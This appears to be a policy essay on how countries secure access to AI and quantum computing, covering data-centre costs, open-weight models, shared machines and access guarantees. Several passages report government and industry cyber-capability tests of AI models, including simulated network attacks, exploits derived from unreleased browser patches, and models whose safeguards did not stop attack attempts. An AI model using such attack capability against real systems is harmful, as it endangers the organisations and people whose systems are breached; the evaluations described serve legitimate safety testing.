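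Supporters reply that a reserve is supposed to have spare capacity, as a fire service does. That justifies some idle machines, but only if the government has decided which services would move to them in an emergency and has practised the move. Governments can also limit the risk by building in stages, or by paying for use, as the EU plans to do. Tanner and colleagues prefer managed interdependence, in which countries reduce their risks through alliances and partnerships. A country can take that approach and still have a small domestic cluster.

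A site that draws 150 megawatts all year uses 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 375,000 European homes at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. The 2,000-accelerator cluster uses about as much as 7,500 homes. Industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice the American price, and critics see this as a reason not to build there. If the prices were $160 and $80 per megawatt-hour, the larger site would pay an extra $105 million a year. Replacing $3.5 billion of hardware every four years costs about $875 million a year. Expensive power is therefore a handicap, but a much smaller cost than the chips.

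Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common estimate for this method, the 150-megawatt site would use 2.4 billion litres a year, about what 50,000 Europeans use at home. Operators can greatly reduce this by circulating the same water in a closed loop. France's Adastra2, a small addition to a national supercomputer, uses liquid cooling throughout and carries away 97 per cent of its heat in warm water. Closed systems can need more electricity in hot weather, so a dry country may have to choose between saving water and saving electricity.

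People who live near a new domestic data centre have to share their energy and water with it, even if it replaces computing that the country would otherwise rent abroad and so adds nothing to the world's total use. Microsoft and G42 planned to start with 100 megawatts in Kenya and eventually reach a gigawatt, which is about two-fifths of the highest demand the country's grid has ever met. Unless new power stations are built first, Kenyan homes and factories would compete for electricity with a data centre whose customers may mostly be elsewhere.

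## Can open models, shared machines and access guarantees narrow the gap?

Most countries cannot afford to train a frontier model or build a large quantum computer, so they need reliable access to someone else's. They can run open-weight models, share machines with other countries, or ask producer states to guarantee continued access. Open models have helped the most so far, followed by shared machines and then guarantees.

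### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before its Chinese developer, Moonshot, released the weights. They tested only how well it could attack computers, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The test on browser flaws gave credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent from such partial credit, but it never ran code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models ran such code for about half of the flaws.

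The simulated company network had about 20 machines, and the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well ahead of the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. The leading American models, which ran without their safeguards, got much further than Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders, so the models did not have to avoid setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

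Moonshot has since published the weights of a successor, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has released GLM-5.3. The estimates below show how many months the best open models trail the best closed ones. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

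| Who measured | When | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber attacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face | December 2026 | Selected benchmarks | 2 to 5 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI saw it narrow, but according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, CAISI had concluded in May from tests in five subjects that it was growing. They may disagree partly because developers can prepare for public tests. The comparison of public and private tests in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Hugging Face's figures, the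 lag is roughly four to ten months rather than two to five.

Open models are much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. A health ministry with little money may care more about those prices than about a half-year lag.

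All these comparisons use closed models that the testers could reach, so they leave out any stronger ones that the companies keep for themselves.

### Keeping a copy and waiting for the next one

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, so they fit on a portable drive. A downloaded copy has no connection to Moonshot, the model's developer, so neither the company nor the Chinese government can switch it off or change it. For the same reason, a developer who discovers that an open model helps people make weapons cannot ban those users, repair or filter their copies, or take the model back.

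Running the model is harder than storing it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators together. At the H100's original price, those chips alone would cost about $2.2 million. A country with a national cluster of 2,000 accelerators could run about 30 copies, but a country with none would have to rent them, and would again need someone's permission. The chips don't have to be American, since Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own. But Huawei makes few of them, and the buyer would depend on China for both the model and the hardware.

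A saved model also falls further behind over time. Suppose a country stores an open model that is seven months behind the frontier, and no better open model is released. Two years later, the stored model is 31 months behind. That may not matter for translating documents, but it matters for security. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could read fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and work out how to attack unpatched browsers. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender whose model is much older than the attacker's may not find such flaws in time.

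Dependent states therefore need to know whether companies, above all Chinese ones, will keep publishing open models. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state news report that presents them as a way to bridge the world's "intelligence gap". Beijing could hold back later models, as Washington did with American ones, and the companies may also struggle to make them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure on their supply of computing and on their use of American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences against copying cut the reasoning text that others could extract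 from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If copying has driven much of China's progress, the lag should grow during 2027.

Moonshot has a commercial reason to keep publishing, though. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Published weights let companies with spare chips serve the customers that Moonshot cannot. Open-weight models also come from outside China. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first, Beam, in October 2026, though with 501 billion parameters it is much smaller than Kimi K3.

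Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open model in reserve, with its weights on local machines and staff who have practised switching. This is good advice that governments can follow without anyone's permission, but it protects much better against a sudden cut-off than against a slow decline.

### The American argument over Chinese models

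In July 2026 there were reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from nearly 200 start-ups and their supporters warning that a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. The start-ups had a clear interest in the decision, and the letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding companies backed by the investor Y Combinator ran most of their working services on open models.

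Larger companies followed two days later with a statement organised by Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accepted that some copying through distillation is unlawful, but asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia gains from open models in any case, because the people who run them need chips.

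Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test that July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a real example of the defensive argument for open models, but Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

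Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies had been warning officials about powerful open models. Critics suspected them of using safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI later signed the Microsoft statement. In its own statement, Anthropic denies wanting a ban on open weights and asks for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It worries most about biology, because an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccination campaign would take years.

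Testing before publication is the strongest of these proposals because it comes at the last moment when anyone can still prevent misuse. But an American law cannot make Moonshot test a model before it publishes the weights in Beijing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. American officials have power over chips and over companies that host models in the United States. A ban on use would mostly affect law-abiding Americans, since criminals and foreign agencies could keep their copies. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares such a ban with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for Americans while Chinese brands spread in other countries.

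According to Zhou, there was no general ban by mid-October, but Congress was considering narrower rules. One bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A Senate proposal for the Defense Department would also cover models derived from Chinese ones. Under such rules, a software company in Nairobi or Munich that builds on Kimi K3 could lose the chance to sell to the American government, and might choose an American model to be safe. Its country's ability to fall back on such models would then depend partly on American rules, even with the weights stored locally.

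### Who gets time on a shared machine?

EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers jointly for the EU and participating countries, divides a machine's time largely according to who paid for it. The EU paid for half of LUMI, in Finland, so EuroHPC allocates half of the machine's computing time. A group of European countries shares the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Researchers compete for the EU's share of computing time. Expert reviewers judge large applications on scientific quality, likely impact and the work plan, and successful researchers pay nothing if they publish their results. Start-ups and small companies can get time for AI work through a quicker procedure, which offers up to 5,000 GPU-hours to beginners and up to 50,000 to more experienced users. Larger awards require a fuller review. Purely commercial users pay, and can have no more than a fifth of the EU's time.

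An award of 50,000 GPU-hours is equivalent to about 70 GPUs running for a month. That is plenty for adapting an existing model, but training SK Telecom's A.X K1, which is not at the frontier, took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC gives a small company in Slovenia or Portugal far more computing than it could afford, but not enough to compete with OpenAI. Applicants must also come from participating countries, which excludes most of the world.

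Quantum computers raise the question of fair shares more sharply, because there are so few good ones. OpenSuperQPlus is a European project to build a large quantum computer with superconducting circuits, and it commissioned a short article on who should use it. Lane and Vermaas (2025), in *Exploring fair access to quantum computing*, prefer allocation by need to allocation by payment. The researchers they surveyed leaned more towards scientific merit. Each rule would favour different people:

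| Rule | Likely to do well | Likely to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Small universities, students, public projects such as forecasting water shortages | Experts with good ideas who have other machines to use |
| Merit | Established research groups | Newcomers with no record of results |
| Payment | Drug companies and banks | Useful work that nobody can sell |

Need is an appealing basis for allocating machine time, but it is hard to apply. A water agency may badly need better forecasts but have no quantum method that would improve them, so its hours on the machine would be wasted. Lane and Vermaas also suggest favouring ambitious projects that are closer to the market, to help European start-ups grow, but this would often give time to companies that already have money and expertise. A shared-machine project could instead reserve some hours for each purpose, much as EuroHPC does, and pay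 for training alongside the hours it reserves for newcomers.

More than 60 per cent of the surveyed researchers put quantum computing research or fundamental physics first, and only 8 per cent thought the general public had a legitimate claim to access. Over 95 per cent considered public benefits inside the EU important. More than half saw little relevance in advancing EU interests abroad or addressing global inequality, usually because European taxpayers had paid for the machine. The article does not give the number of respondents, and all of them worked on the project, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the results suggest that even publicly funded scientists, who generally like openness, would offer poorer countries little unless somebody else paid.

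Security concerns also limit access. Lane and Vermaas mention that users might decrypt secret messages, guess passwords or learn enough to copy the machine, and EU states must also apply export controls. Decryption is a remote risk for now, because the project's long-term goal is about 1,000 qubits, roughly a thousandth of what Gidney estimated would be needed to break a common RSA key. Protecting the design is a better reason for care today, though someone who submits calculations over the internet learns much less about a machine than a visiting engineer does. Security is therefore a weak reason to refuse students early remote access, but it would become a stronger one if a machine came close to the size needed for codebreaking.

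Two international schemes try to reach people these projects leave out. The Open Quantum Institute, based at CERN in Geneva, helps teams look for uses of quantum computing that serve the UN's development goals. It has produced a collection of proposed uses and runs an education consortium, which Lane and Vermaas cite as an example of early access building understanding. This work is useful for training people, but proposals about farming or medicine have changed little in practice because today's machines are too small.

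UNESCO's scheme for researchers from developing countries relies on a single IBM computer. Even if the scheme had exclusive use of it for a year, the more than 150 countries without a national quantum strategy would get about 58 hours each. That could support many student exercises, since a small calculation takes seconds, but few national research programmes. Since IBM already gives anyone some free access, the scheme mostly adds teaching and contacts.

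### What a host can refuse and what it can see

In November 2026 TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure. A new US licensing rule for large rentals to Chinese companies took effect the same month. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule because such chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He evidently sees renting and selling as the same thing. Few other countries face such a rule, but anyone who uses a foreign machine could become subject to one.

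The host may also learn what its users are doing. Someone who rents a quantum computer normally sends the full list of operations, and a company's list might reveal which molecule it is studying. Blind quantum computing can prevent this:

1. The user prepares single qubits with secret random settings and sends them to the host.
2. The host links the qubits together.
3. The user tells the host how to measure each one, with the secret setting mixed into the instruction.
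4. The host returns results that look random to it, and the user, who knows the settings, decodes them.

In 2024, scientists at Oxford demonstrated the main steps of blind quantum computing, which lets a user run a computation on a remote quantum computer without revealing it to the host. But the user needs equipment to prepare or measure qubits and a quantum link to the host, which few people in poor countries have. For AI, newer Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor and let a remote user check what software is running. The user then has to trust Nvidia's design instead of the cloud operator's staff.

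This kind of privacy makes misuse harder to stop. A host that cannot read a calculation cannot tell a battery simulation from an attempt to break a code, so it has to rely on checking who its customers are. Neither method protects users from being refused access, because the host can always turn the machine off.

### Promises of access

The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption from the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that dependent states should negotiate before the next crisis. They want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if the producer state cuts them off anyway. They also propose that cyber security agencies and operators of essential services in allied countries keep their access even when other users lose it.

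Woodward and Rogoyski point to energy and defence as examples to follow. The US Defense Department has agreements with Britain, Japan, India and others that let each side ask the other to prioritise its orders, though these are not legally binding. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency, by contrast, must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Each member controls its stocks, so it can rely on them regardless of what exporters have promised. The nearest equivalent in AI is a saved copy of an open model and enough accelerators to run it.

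An access guarantee would cost the producer state little money, because customers would keep paying for the service. But the state would lose the freedom to act immediately, and a president who believes a model is dangerous is unlikely to wait for a consultation to finish. Compensation would make the guarantee easier to believe. The government would have to pay it, because ordinary contracts usually excuse a supplier that is obeying a government order. To limit misuse, the guarantee could cover named hospitals, banks and agencies that accept security checks and keep records of use, which is much easier than vouching for everyone in a country.

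A group of middle powers could buy its own machines instead. One small step in this direction is the supercomputer that Emirati money and American chips made possible in India in 2026. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would cost $5–7 billion. Over four years, that is about $1.3–1.8 billion a year before staff and electricity, roughly CERN's annual budget. Members could contribute according to national income, as CERN's do. The data centre would still have less than a fifth of the accelerators at SpaceX's largest site. Members might trust the project more if the machines were in two or three countries, so that no single host could shut out the rest, but the United States could still refuse to sell the next generation of chips. The partners would also need common rules on which customers to reject, or a customer rejected by one country would apply through another.

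The United Nations includes the countries that most need help, but it has little computing or money to offer them. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither supplies machines. António Guterres, the secretary-general, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. The fund could pay for 20 to 30 data centres with 2,000 accelerators each if it all went on hardware, though much of it would be better spent on training and electricity. Contributions would be voluntary, which makes it hard for a government to plan around them. The fund could restrict misuse by paying for particular projects and auditing them.

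Britain's proposal is mainly about safety and does not promise to supply computing power. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments or developers would have to pay testers to do the checks, but this costs far less than building data centres. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so other countries would have reason to trust the compact only if the United States and China let outsiders check their developers.

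The compact might still widen access indirectly. In September the White House wanted to test new models before Britain did. If governments trusted one another's tests and security, Washington would have less reason to make an ally wait. Countries without frontier models would probably want more. The nuclear treaty offered civilian technology in return for inspections. An AI agreement that required these countries to accept safety rules without offering them access would give them little reason to join.
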